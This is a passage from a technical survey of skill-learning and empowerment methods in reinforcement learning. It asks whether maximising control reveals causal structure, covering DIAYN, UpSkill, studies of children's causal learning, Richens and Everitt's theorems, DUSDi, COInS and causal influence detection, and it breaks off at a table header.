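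### UpSkill: different answers from a language model

*UpSkill* addresses problems that a language model may attempt several times. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers tends to make a model's attempts similar, so extra attempts add little. *UpSkill* puts a label such as "Strategy 3" before the problem and rewards the model for answers that depend on the label. With five attempts, the model uses each of five labels once.

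The paper describes this as an adaptation of CSF, but the reward is closer to that of DADS. For each token, or piece of text, y in an answer to problem x, the model receives

log [ p(y | x, z, earlier tokens) / ((1/N) Σ p(y | x, z′, earlier tokens)) ]

where the sum runs over all N labels. No decoder is necessary, because the model can calculate the probability of its own text under every label. There is no φ and no measure of distance.

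*UpSkill* treats the total reward over an answer as an estimate of mutual information, but this total can be much too high. Suppose each of five labels makes the model write a different word 100 times. The answer can carry at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, of information about the label, and the first word already provides all of it. The reward still adds 1.61 nats for every word, or 161 in total, because it treats the five labels as equally likely each time.

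The main test used 2,000 grade-school arithmetic problems for training and 500 for testing. The table shows the percentage-point change after this training in how often at least one of the model's five answers was correct.

| Model | Reward for correctness | Correctness and label information |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +2.8 | +3.6 |
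| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | +5.2 | −9.8 |

Qwen gained 5.2 points when trained with the information reward alone, without any correct answers. The main results for Qwen and Llama include only runs in which training succeeded, so they probably overstate what a new user should expect. The benefit didn't generally carry over to a programming test, where the Llama model trained with both rewards did substantially worse than the original.

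In a smaller experiment, encouraging varied answers made single attempts less accurate. A small network trained only for correctness on arithmetic puzzles was right 79.3% of the time, whether it had one attempt or five. With the information reward, the chance that at least one of five attempts was right rose to 89.7%, but single attempts were right only 39.0% of the time. The network had learned to use different arithmetic operations for different labels, and some of those operations suited only some of the puzzles. Qwen and Llama didn't lose single-attempt accuracy in this way, perhaps because a model can word its reasoning differently and still reach the same answer.

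That freedom brings back the problem of distance, because two answers that make the same argument in different words can earn the full reward for being distinguishable. *UpSkill* also tested a reward based on differences in meaning, but the results were either statistically insignificant or negative.

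## Does maximising control reveal causal structure?

During training, a skill-learning agent runs thousands of experiments in which it picks a skill at random, carries it out and observes the result. It can learn what its own actions do, but it may learn nothing about how other parts of the world affect one another, because worlds with different causal structures can give it the same data and the same reward.

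### The skill label as a coin toss

In the umbrella example, the open umbrella and the rain shared 1 bit of information because clouds caused both. A skill label can't come to share information with the state in this way. In DIAYN, the agent draws the label z from a fixed distribution before the episode starts, so nothing in the environment influences z, and nothing influences both z and the later states. The probability of a state given the label is therefore the probability that would result from setting the label from outside, which Pearl writes with the word "do":

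p(s | z) = p(s | do(z))

The agent draws a skill label Z at random before it acts, so if the mutual information I(Z; S) is positive, the choice of skill affects the state S. Mutual information is symmetric, but a state can't affect a label that the agent drew earlier. Medical trials that assign treatments at random rely on the same reasoning.

Salge and colleagues describe causal information flow, the mutual information between a variable that someone sets independently and a later variable. When the distribution over skills is fixed, I(Z; S) is exactly the causal information flow from the skill label to the state. Empowerment is the largest such flow that any distribution over the agent's choices could produce.

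The argument fails if a method changes the labels after the episode. In *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) speed up policy training by replacing an episode's label with one that the decoder infers from the final state. The new label depends on the outcome, so the episode no longer shows what the label caused. They train the decoder on the original labels, so it still learns from a randomised experiment.

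A positive score on new episodes is therefore good evidence that choosing a different skill changes the outcome, but it doesn't show how.

### The case for a link between control and causal knowledge

The conjecture that control and causal knowledge reinforce each other is much stronger than this. Gopnik, in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, bases it on the interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if setting X to a different value would change Y. An agent that seeks empowerment is looking for exactly the relations that are causal on this account.

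An agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the static is always new. An agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to stay there, since its actions don't affect the static. It has more to gain from a stick, because moving the stick also moves whatever it touches. An infant who discovers this can later use a stick to fetch a toy that is out of reach.

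*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen et al., 2025), which Gopnik co-wrote, adds evidence from child development. When researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, babies as young as three months kicked to make it move. In similar experiments, babies kept acting even when they hardly looked at the result, and they smiled when they caused an effect but not when the same effect happened by itself.

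In another experiment, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car against a block, which made a light come on. They then pushed the car against the block themselves. If the car had moved on its own, they learned to expect the light and looked towards it when the car hit the block, but they didn't try to turn it on. Children start drawing causal conclusions from events without an agent at about four. This suggests that children first learn about causes from the effects of actions, and later from other events.

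### Children, adults and star machines

Yiu and colleagues also ran two studies of their own. In the first, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. On one machine, the slot's size determined the new star's size. Another always made stars of the same size, and the third made stars of random sizes. Participants saw nine stars come out of each machine.

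The first machine gives the agent log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment through its choice of slot. The other two give zero bits, because one always produces the same outcome and the other's outcome doesn't depend on the slot chosen.

Participants then had to make things they hadn't yet seen. The experimenters added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. 46% of children and 81% of adults correctly chose the slot on the first machine, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When asked for hats of particular sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. Both groups also did better than chance when the product was a light bulb and brightness replaced size.

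At the end, participants chose which machine to keep, first for making new things and then for playing. The table gives the percentage who chose each machine.

| Machine | Children, making | Adults, making | Children, playing | Adults, playing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slot determines size | 49 | 75 | 31 | 59 |
| Always the same size | 31 | 18 | 34 | 21 |
| Random size | 20 | 7 | 35 | 20 |

The paper reports some of these percentages, and the rest follow from its test statistics. It reports that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine for making things, which is impossible because 75% chose another machine. The test statistic matches 6.7%.

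In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults operated two machines themselves. On one, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot determined brightness while size varied at random. The experimenters then added a slot to each machine, making eight in all. 45% of children and 63% of adults found the right slot for an extra-large star, and 42% of children and 70% of adults found the right one for an extra-bright star. When choosing a machine to keep for making bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults took the one that controlled size.

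These results show that children notice which features they can control and can apply this knowledge to new objects. The results are weaker evidence that a desire for control drives the learning, because a child who only wanted to complete the task would also choose the machine that gives reliable results. In the play condition, which is the closest to intrinsic motivation because it has no assigned goal, the children split almost evenly among the three machines.

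The experimenters also largely determined what evidence people saw. In the first study a narrator operated the machines, and in the second everyone had to use 18 stars, three in each slot. So neither study could show that people who seek more control learn more about causes. Each machine had only one kind of causal link, from slot to star, so anyone who knew what the slots did knew everything there was to learn.

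### Two worlds with the same score

Gregor and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in 2016. They wrote that agents can often control an environment "perfectly well without much" understanding. Their example was model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how much reward to expect from an action without learning to predict its effects. They added that trying to understand the environment could distract an agent and leave it with less control.

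An agent can learn to control its environment without learning the causal structure behind it. Suppose an agent has a switch, A, and sees two lamps, X and Y. In world 1, the switch controls X, and a light sensor turns Y on whenever X is lit. In world 2, the switch controls both lamps directly. In both worlds, the lamps respond immediately, and the state consists only of whether each lamp is lit.

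If the agent can only use the switch, it sees both lamps lit or both dark in either world. Because the data are the same, training cannot show the agent which world it is in. The best decoder is also the same, and the mutual information between the agent's choice and the state is 1 bit in both worlds.

Suppose the agent also has a button B that sets X directly and overrides the switch. In world 1, Y still copies X, so the agent can reach only the same two states and its empowerment is still 1 bit. In world 2, the agent can set X with the button and Y with the switch, so it can reach all four combinations and its empowerment is 2 bits. The agent can now discover a causal difference between the worlds, because setting X with the button changes Y only in world 1.

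Even then, the score doesn't always identify the structure. In a third world, the switch controls Y, and a sensor turns X on whenever Y is lit. The table gives the empowerment in bits and also includes a button C that sets Y directly.

| Available actions | World 1: A → X → Y | World 2: A → X and A → Y | World 3: A → Y → X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
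| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher could tell all three worlds apart by comparing the two middle rows. An agent with all the controls gets 2 bits in every world, and the same four skills are optimal in each. These skills all set X with B and Y with C, each using a different combination. The agent could find out how the lamps affect each other by pressing one button and leaving the other lamp alone, but it gets no extra reward for doing so. Viteri and colleagues' result for DIAYN is similar, since the optimal skills there used a revealing action at most half the time.

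The number of skills also matters. With only two, the score can't exceed 1 bit, so worlds 1 and 2 would score the same even with button B. But timing can help. If Y took one step to react to X in world 1, an agent that saw every step would see X change first.

The agent's ignorance does no harm until something changes. If someone unplugs X, the switch no longer affects Y in world 1, and the agent's empowerment falls to zero. In world 2, the agent still controls Y, so its empowerment stays at 1 bit. An agent that has used only the switch cannot predict which will happen.

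This example counts against both halves of Gopnik's conjecture in their strongest form. While everything works, an agent that controls only the switch gains no empowerment from knowing which world it is in, so a more accurate causal model doesn't necessarily increase empowerment. The agent can also reach its maximum of 1 bit without that knowledge. It does learn that the switch affects both lamps. The conjecture is much more plausible for the effects of an agent's own actions than for relations between other things.

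Yiu and colleagues' own conditions for an ideal intervention explain the gap. Nothing in the system under study may cause the intervention, it must act directly on its target, and it must affect later variables only through that target. In world 2, the switch fails the last condition for an intervention on X because it also affects Y directly. Yiu and colleagues argue that intentional actions often meet all the conditions, but acknowledge that no formal theory yet connects causal learning with empowerment.

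An agent can also gain empowerment by changing the world instead of learning about it. Yiu and colleagues compare these two routes to engineering and science. Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek states from which many skills are possible, and in the survival game Crafter the agents built a house. A house may increase what an agent can do next without improving its knowledge of how the game works.

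### What the agent can afford to ignore

Gregor and colleagues tested what happens when much of the environment is beyond the agent's control. They added two randomly moving distractors to the four-room grid. The agent saw them, but they did not affect it. The agent reached the same empowerment with the distractors as without them.

In the other test, the agent saw a pair of handwritten digits. It had five actions: leave both digits alone, or raise or lower either digit by one, with 9 and 0 treated as neighbours. After each action, the environment picked random images of the current digits from a collection of 60,000. This allowed 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, but the agent could choose between only 100 pairs of digits. Ten actions are just enough to get from any pair of digits to any other.

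After training, the estimated empowerment was 4.6 nats, which Gregor and colleagues convert to 99.5 states. Because 4.6 is rounded, the result is better described as at least 95 of the possible 100 states. Without being told which digit an image showed, the agent learned to treat different images of a 7 as equivalent, because its actions could select a 7 but not a particular handwritten one. Kwon's corrected reward, which includes information from chance, would also have counted the random choice of image.

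This is the best evidence that maximising control can produce a representation with causal content. The learned categories correspond to what the agent's actions change. But an agent that ignores whatever it can't control will ignore some causes. Clouds cause rain, for example, and an agent that can affect neither gets no reward for representing either.

There is an important exception. An uncontrollable variable matters if it changes what the agent's actions do. Suppose a switch works normally on half of all days and in reverse on the others. An agent that can't tell which kind of day it is has an empowerment of 0, because either position of the switch is equally likely to light the lamp. An agent that can tell has 1 bit every day. Salge and colleagues give the general rule, in which K is whatever the agent knows about its situation and R is the full state of the world:

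E(no knowledge) ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

The last two quantities are averages over situations. Better knowledge of the situation therefore never lowers average empowerment and can raise it. This is a sound version of the first half of Gopnik's conjecture. It gives an agent a reason to represent how the switch is wired, but not what causes rain that affects none of its actions.

### How the decoder shapes the representation

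The type of decoder also affects what the agent learns to distinguish. Choi and colleagues treat several methods as versions of one method whose decoders differ in how much they can learn. The simplest decoder, a fixed Gaussian like the one in Hierarchical Empowerment, weights all state dimensions equally.

A decoder that learns a separate variance for each dimension can already detect control. Choi and colleagues tested this with a point that moved in two dimensions, one of them disturbed by random gusts of wind. The decoder learned a spread of 0.368 for the calm dimension and 1.648 for the windy one, so in their stated reward an error in the calm dimension counts about 4.5 times as much. The two values are almost exactly e⁻¹ and e^0.5, so they may be limits on the parameter rather than measurements of the wind. Either way, the decoder gave the smaller spread to the dimension that was easier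 to control.

Choi and colleagues hid the point's position by giving the agent only scrambled mixtures of its two coordinates. A linear decoder still recovered the underlying two-dimensional space, up to rotation and reflection. This shows how many independent directions the agent can move in, but it doesn't identify the original variables, because a recovered coordinate could be a mixture of both. A causal graph needs separate variables, so this kind of representation would not be enough on its own to build one.

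A neural network can learn more complicated distinctions, but these may be artefacts of training. With 20 skills, a flexible decoder identified the skill 91% of the time, but the boundaries it drew between the skills' regions were jagged. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the decoder fitting the nearly random behaviour of the untrained policy. Limiting how sharply the decoder's output could change smoothed the boundaries and raised accuracy to 96%. With 50 skills, however, the same limit lowered accuracy from 83% to 78%.

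### What a new task may need

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which objectives keep enough information to reuse a learned representation for a task with its own reward. They allow two states to share a representation only if every action has the same long-term value in both under the best policy.

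They compared three objectives. With φ for the representation now, φ′ for the representation at a later step and a for the action, these are

- forward information: I(φ′; φ, a)
- state-only information: I(φ′; φ)
- inverse information: I(a; φ′ | φ)

The inverse objective is the closest to empowerment, and Rakelly and colleagues cite variational intrinsic control as a related method. Their forward information differs from the forward form of mutual information in DADS.

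For consecutive steps, the chain rule connects the three:

I(φ′; φ, a) = I(φ′; φ) + I(a; φ′ | φ)

Forward information is the information the current state provides about the next state, plus what the action adds. Rakelly and colleagues prove that a representation maximising this sum keeps enough information for any reward that depends on the state, provided the data cover every state and the networks learn perfectly. Maximising either part alone does not guarantee this, and they give a small example for each part in which the resulting representation allows only half the best possible return.

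They then tested this in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each representation on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and trained an agent to play using it. The agent doesn't control the fruit, so the fruit contributes nothing to inverse information. As expected, the inverse representation recorded the fruit's position poorly, and agents that used it learned more slowly and ended with lower scores.

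In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action fully determined the gripper's next position, so its present position did not help predict its future one. Recovering the gripper's position from the state-only representation was about as accurate as guessing. Forward information worked in both versions. Randomly coloured circles in the background widened the differences between the objectives.

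Rakelly and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's inverse representation might leave out a red light, because the car doesn't control the light. Also training the representation to predict immediate reward doesn't solve the problem, since two states can give the same reward now and lead to different rewards later.

The result applies to the representation, not directly to the skill-learning agent. In DIAYN, for instance, the policy network receives the full state, so it could still use the fruit's position even if the decoder discarded it. The danger arises when someone uses the decoder's representation in place of the state. Maximising forward information avoids this danger, but the representation then retains all predictable information, useful or not. It also doesn't recover causal structure, since a representation can preserve the values of X and Y without showing which affects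 the other.

### When an agent must have a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that seems at first to settle the dispute in Gopnik's favour. The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision from some observations and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone then intervenes on the environment, and the agent knows what the intervention was but gets no chance to practise. If it still decides optimally after every intervention in a broad class, then in almost all such problems its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of all the variables that affect the payoff. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak links.

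The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose X may affect Y, both are 0 or 1, and the agent gets a point for guessing Y. With probability p someone sets Y to 0, and otherwise they set X to 1. Let θ be the probability that Y is 1 when X is set to 1. The probability that Y is 1 is then (1 − p)θ, and the best guess changes from 1 to 0 when this falls below one half. If the agent changes its guess at p = 0.375, then θ must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. Repeating this with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y.

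The two lamps are a simpler example. Suppose the switch is on and the agent knows that someone has unplugged X. Y is dark in world 1 and lit in world 2. An agent that predicts Y correctly in both worlds must behave differently in each, so its policy must contain the causal fact that it couldn't learn from the switch alone.

Richens and Everitt conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where "understanding" means a causal model. This doesn't contradict Gregor and colleagues, who were writing about control of an environment that stays the same.

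The theorem's main premise doesn't hold for typical skill-learning agents. It requires an agent to make good decisions after interventions on every relevant variable, but a DIAYN or METRA agent normally trains in one unchanging environment where only the skill label is random. These agents can fail after much smaller changes, such as the random starting positions tested by Park and colleagues.

The theorem also assumes one fixed, known payoff, whereas the reward in DIAYN changes as the decoder learns. One could avoid this problem by choosing a payoff after training, such as reaching a particular place, but the theorem would still imply nothing about variables that don't affect that payoff.

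Richens and Everitt also assumed that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect the payoff, which excludes almost everything a robot does. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result without this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, and extend it to sequences of decisions in partly hidden environments. Their result still requires agents to adapt to changes in the environment.

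The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, and so can't become robust in the required sense. The theorem therefore supports the sceptical side for an agent with only the switch, because its data fit both worlds and no amount of empowerment training can prepare it for every change to the lamps.

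### New goals and changed worlds

A later theorem replaces changes in the environment with changes in the goal, which is closer to what skill learning is for. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can carry out goals with up to n steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

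√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together. The agent's first action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and the method estimates the probabilities from many such choices. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

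Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next step, even optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. A DIAYN agent with 20 labels also falls outside the main theorem, because it can repeat 20 behaviours but can't take an arbitrary sequence of states as its goal. A method that learned to reach any sequence of states would come much closer to meeting the theorem's premises.

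Such an agent would have a model of what each action does in each state. This is causal knowledge, but it may leave out how variables affect one another within a single step. Richens and colleagues note that almost any table of transition probabilities fits either X affecting Y or Y affecting X within a step. An agent can use the table to plan optimally for every goal without knowing which variable affects the other. They conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. Maximising control with a fixed set of actions gives an agent no reason to acquire that extra knowledge. This is why some later methods learn a causal graph explicitly.

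## 2021 to 2026: Methods that build causal structure into skills and empowerment

Most skill-learning methods treat the state as one list of numbers or one image. Since 2021 several methods have used a factored state instead, with a separate variable for each object or property. In some of these methods, each part of a skill controls one object, or a skill consists of making two objects interact. Others estimate which variables the agent's actions affect and use the estimate to guide exploration.

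In these methods, a person usually chooses the variables, and the agent learns how to control them or how they affect one another. Most of the evidence for the methods is that agents earn more reward on later tasks. This is weak evidence of causal knowledge, because better exploration can raise rewards even if the learned causal structure is wrong. A few experiments also compare the learned structure with the true one, or remove the empowerment term to see what it contributes.

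### One skill component for each variable

A DIAYN skill has a single label, and changing it can change everything the agent controls at once. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car whose speed, steering and headlights all change whenever the agent switches skills. To turn on only the headlights, the agent has to find a skill that leaves the speed and steering unchanged.

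Their method, DUSDi, splits the label into components, one for each variable. If each component has five values, the car has 125 combinations, but the agent can change the headlight component and keep the other two. The objective is

Σ [ I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ I(S⁻ⁱ; Zⁱ) ]

where Zⁱ is the component for variable Sⁱ, S⁻ⁱ stands for all the other variables, and the sum runs over the components. The first term rewards a component for affecting its own variable, and the second penalises it for affecting the rest. DIAYN's mutual information between the whole state and the whole skill would not achieve this. Shuffling the 125 combinations leaves that information unchanged, so nothing ties a component to a particular variable.

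The weight λ has to be less than 1 because an agent can sometimes change one variable only through another. Suppose a robot can move a ball only by pushing it with a stick, and the ball's component has four values, each of which sends the ball to a different place. The ball's position carries 2 bits of information about the component, but so does the stick's position. The robot would gain nothing by moving the ball if λ were 1, but it gains 1.8 bits when λ is 0.1, the value Hu and colleagues use.

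DUSDi estimates the first term with a decoder that predicts Zⁱ from variable i, and the second with a decoder that predicts Zⁱ from the other variables. Both estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound is safe for the reward, but in the penalty it can hide unwanted effects. For example, if a component has two equally likely values and each always produces a different value of another variable, the true information in the penalty is 1 bit, but an untrained decoder that always assigns 50% to each value gives an estimate of 0. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and keep the lower bound because upper bounds on mutual information are complicated to compute.

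The reward sums two terms per variable, so it is noisy when there are many variables. DUSDi therefore learns a separate prediction of future reward for each component and sums the predictions. A single combined prediction worked equally well in a simple shooting game but much less well in two larger environments. One had ten agents and ten stations, and each agent could use only one station. The other simulated a household robot.

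In the same three worlds, Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with a version of DIAYN that had the same divided labels but kept DIAYN's objective. The table gives a score between 0 and 1, averaged over three runs, for how closely each component is tied to a single variable.

| Environment | DUSDi | DIAYN with divided labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shooting game | 0.864 | 0.016 |
| Ten agents | 0.705 | 0.002 |
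| Household robot | 0.833 | 0.017 |

The DIAYN skills did affect the variables. A separate score measures how well one can predict variables and skills from each other, and DIAYN reached 0.75 to 0.82, not far below DUSDi's 0.85 to 0.90. But each component of a DIAYN skill affected many variables at once.

DUSDi first learned skills for four million steps without a task reward. With those skills fixed, a second policy then learned to choose among them in 13 tasks. DUSDi did better than DIAYN, METRA and several exploration methods on most tasks that involved controlling many things together, but only about as well as them on a walking robot, where every task was about moving the body. Learning became faster still when the researchers specified which variables each part of the task reward depended on.

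The researchers supplied the variables and assigned a component to each. In one test with images of the ten agents, a separately trained network extracted the objects, and DUSDi performed about as well as it did with the true variables.

The agent draws every component at random, so the scores in the table come from a randomised experiment and show which component affects which variable. They don't show how the variables affect one another, and the penalty discourages the agent from using one variable to change another. If each of the two lamps discussed earlier had its own button, a DUSDi agent would learn to use each button for its lamp and would never need to find out whether one lamp switches on the other.

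Like DIAYN, DUSDi also doesn't reward skills for covering more distance. Hu and colleagues suggested combining divided skills with objectives that aren't based on mutual information. SUSD, a method from 2026, does this with a distance-based reward like METRA's. Each variable has its own skill component, and the agent earns a separate reward for large changes in each one. A learned model directs practice towards the variables the agent has explored least.

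### Skills that make objects interact

In the video game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks. The agent takes 20 to 100 actions between bounces, so it has difficulty learning which of them led to a point. COInS, the method in *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (Chuck, Black and colleagues, 2023), breaks the game into a chain of shorter problems, in which the actions move the paddle, the paddle redirects the ball, and the ball hits the blocks. It finds this chain by itself and learns one skill for each link.

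It uses a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One quantity "Granger-causes" another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. COInS trains two networks to predict the ball's next state. The passive network receives only the ball's current state, and the active network also receives the paddle's. COInS detects an interaction at any step where the active prediction is good and the passive one is poor:

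log p_active(s′) > ε₁ and log p_passive(s′) < ε₂

Both networks predict the ball's motion well while it flies freely, and both fail when it hits a block, because neither receives the positions of the blocks. Only the active network predicts well when the ball bounces off the paddle, so the test identifies the moments when the paddle affects the ball. Under random play these moments are rare, about one step in 1,000 in Breakout and one in 1,500 for a robot pushing a block. Because an average over all steps could miss the link, COInS scores a link by the average improvement in prediction during detected interactions only.

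COInS then checks which features of the ball change in an interaction. A bounce immediately changes the ball's velocity but not its position, so the goals of the new skill are velocities. The agent learns to bounce the ball at any of four angles. The next skill in the chain uses these angles as its actions and has to choose only once per bounce. The chain grows until no remaining variable passes the test. COInS learns control without a mutual information or empowerment objective.

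In a version of Breakout with 100 blocks worth one point each, COInS averaged 90.7 points after about 300,000 steps, while standard reinforcement learning averaged 85.6 after 5 million. The two methods' scores overlap across runs, so the main gain is in learning speed. HyPE, an earlier method, detects interactions using hand-written physical rules such as proximity. One version of it learned the game even faster but could only return the ball, without choosing an angle.

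In the harder pushing task, a robot arm had to push a block to a goal on a board where 15 of the 25 squares carried a penalty. Doing nothing scored −30 per episode, and standard reinforcement learning converged to that behavior. COInS averaged −21.6 after about 700,000 steps, which is better but still includes many penalties.

Chuck and colleagues also reused the ball skills in six variants of Breakout. They compared COInS with two baselines trained for 5 million steps each, one from scratch and one starting from a network that had already learned the original game. COInS needed 500,000 to 2 million steps in the variants for which they give a figure.

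| Variant | From scratch | Further training | COInS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One target block, with a penalty for each bounce | −5.8 | −5.4 | −3.2 |
| The same, with ten unbreakable blocks in the way | −7.1 | −6.1 | −4.2 |
| A large block to hit with a single bounce | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Five blocks that earn a point and five that lose one | 2.9 | −7.0 | 3.6 |
| Unbreakable blocks in the centre, with a penalty for each bounce | −37 | −42 | −12 |
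| Getting the ball close to a chosen block | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

These results show that skills built around interactions transfer well to new tasks with the same paddle and ball. Chuck and colleagues did not compare them with skills learned by maximising mutual information, so any advantage over those skills is untested. They left such methods out because they considered that Breakout, with 104 objects, and the pushing task, with 18, had too many states for those methods to cover.

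Granger's test measures prediction, so the results are also weaker evidence about causes than the word "causal" suggests. If a robot opens its umbrella in the morning because of the clouds, that action helps predict the afternoon's rain and would therefore Granger-cause it. COInS guards against one version of this problem by training the passive network on data in which the agent acted without regard to the ball. If the agent always moved the paddle under the ball, the passive network could predict every bounce from the ball alone, and the test would miss the paddle's effect. Chuck and colleagues supplied the variables and thresholds, and found that using proximity to identify steps without interactions made training much smoother.

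COInS learns a single chain of pairs, which doesn't suit a task such as cutting fruit, where a hand has to move a knife and the knife has to touch the fruit. In SkiLD (2024), each skill specifies a small graph of which variables should affect which others, and a label that distinguishes different outcomes of the same interaction. The agent earns a reward when it produces the specified graph, and a higher-level policy favours graphs that the agent has rarely produced. Like COInS, SkiLD needs separate variables and a way to detect which of them interacted at each step.

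Knowing when objects interact can help even without a learned causal test. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that learn to reach goals by contrasting states they reached with other states. An object the robot isn't touching moves independently of it, so an error in predicting the moment of contact carries forward into every later prediction. The researchers focused training on goals near likely contacts, using a contact distance they set by hand. This improved performance by about 19.8% on average in simulation and raised a real air-hockey robot's success rate from 25% to 60%.

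### How much an action can affect one object

A robot arm can move a cup when it is close enough to touch it and has no effect on it from across the table. A single causal graph for the whole task has to include an arrow from action to cup, since contact is possible at some point. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask whether the arrow is active in the current situation. Their measure, causal action influence, is the information that the next action carries about the next state of object j:

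Cʲ(s) = I(A; S′ⱼ | S = s)

If an arm beside a cup has two equally likely actions, one that pushes the cup and one that leaves it alone, its influence on the cup is 1 bit. If the arm is across the table, its influence is 0 because neither action moves the cup. The measure depends on the situation, not the action taken, so an arm beside the cup has influence even while it moves away.

One-step empowerment is the maximum of this kind of information over all ways of choosing actions. Seitzer and colleagues instead choose actions uniformly at random, which gives a lower bound that is easier to compute. The bound can be loose. In the earlier example where 99 of 100 actions lead to the same state, it is less than a tenth of the maximum. But they prove that if any policy reveals an effect, every policy that gives all actions nonzero probability will too, so uniform choice is enough to detect influence.

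The method estimates the measure by training a network to predict the object's next state from the current state and the action. It samples 64 actions and calculates how far each prediction diverges from the average of all 64. The table compares this method with other ways of detecting influence in two simulations, one where the agent slides an object along a line and one where a robot arm picks up a block. A score of 1 means every state with influence ranks above every state without it.

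| Method | Sliding | Picking up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Causal action influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Contact information from the simulator | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Entropy of the object's next state | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a neural network | 0.13 | 0.44 |

This is direct evidence that the method identifies a causal relation, although for the robot arm the researchers had to approximate the correct answers from how far the arm can move in one step. The entropy score fails because an object's next state can be uncertain even when the agent has no influence on it, which is why empowerment subtracts a second term.

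Seitzer and colleagues then gave the robot arm the influence measure as its only reward. Within 2,000 episodes it learned to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air. This reward directed the arm towards a useful object, unlike the reward for the half-cheetahs that lay still in different poses, but the designers had chosen that object in advance.

When the arm also had a task reward, it reached a 60% success rate four times as fast with the influence bonus as without it. The algorithm was otherwise the same, so this comparison does show that seeking influence produced the gain. Choosing exploratory actions by their predicted effect on the block, instead of at random, roughly doubled the speed of learning. Prioritizing replay of past episodes in which the arm had more influence also helped, including when a rotating table moved the object without the arm's involvement. With all three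 techniques, the arm reached 95% success in 3,000 episodes.

The method requires a complete set of variables as well as a choice of object. It measures only the agent's influence, and Seitzer and colleagues leave influence between objects to future work. In the example with the switch and two lamps, it would measure 1 bit of influence over each lamp, whether the switch controls both or the first lamp turns on the second.

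### Learning a causal graph while exploring

*Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two halves of Gopnik's conjecture in one algorithm, ECL. ECL learns which variables affect which others and uses that structure to explore, in the hope that exploring with more control will yield better data about causes.

ECL first trains a dense model, which predicts each variable's next value from all the current variables and actions. It then learns a mask, a table of ones and zeros that shows which inputs matter for each prediction. The agent doesn't need a candidate graph. ECL can learn the mask with either of two existing techniques. One tests whether leaving out an input makes the prediction worse, given all the others. The other penalises the model for every link it uses. Applying the mask to the dense model gives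 the causal model.

ECL then alternates between improving the mask and training an exploration policy. The stated objective for exploration is the difference between the agent's empowerment according to the causal model and according to the dense one:

E(s | M) − E(s)

Cao and colleagues rewrite this as a difference between two entropies plus a divergence, and in practice they train on the divergence alone:

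E over a of D( p(s′ | s, a, M) ‖ p(s′ | s, a) )

This version rewards actions for which the two models' predictions differ, rather than rewarding control. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp nine times in ten, but the mask is missing that link, so the causal model predicts 50:50. Pressing the button earns a reward of 0.51 nats, which is useful because the new data can reveal the missing link. Once the mask includes the link, both models predict 90% and the reward is zero, although the agent still controls the lamp. The bonus is closer to DISDAIN's reward for disagreement among decoders than to empowerment.

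The researchers checked the learned graphs in a simulation of ten objects whose colours affect one another according to a known graph. They compared ECL with CDL (2022), which uses the same tests of whether inputs matter; REG (2021), which penalises links; and GRADER (2022), a separate method for learning causal graphs. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found.

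| Method | Chain | Collider | Full graph |
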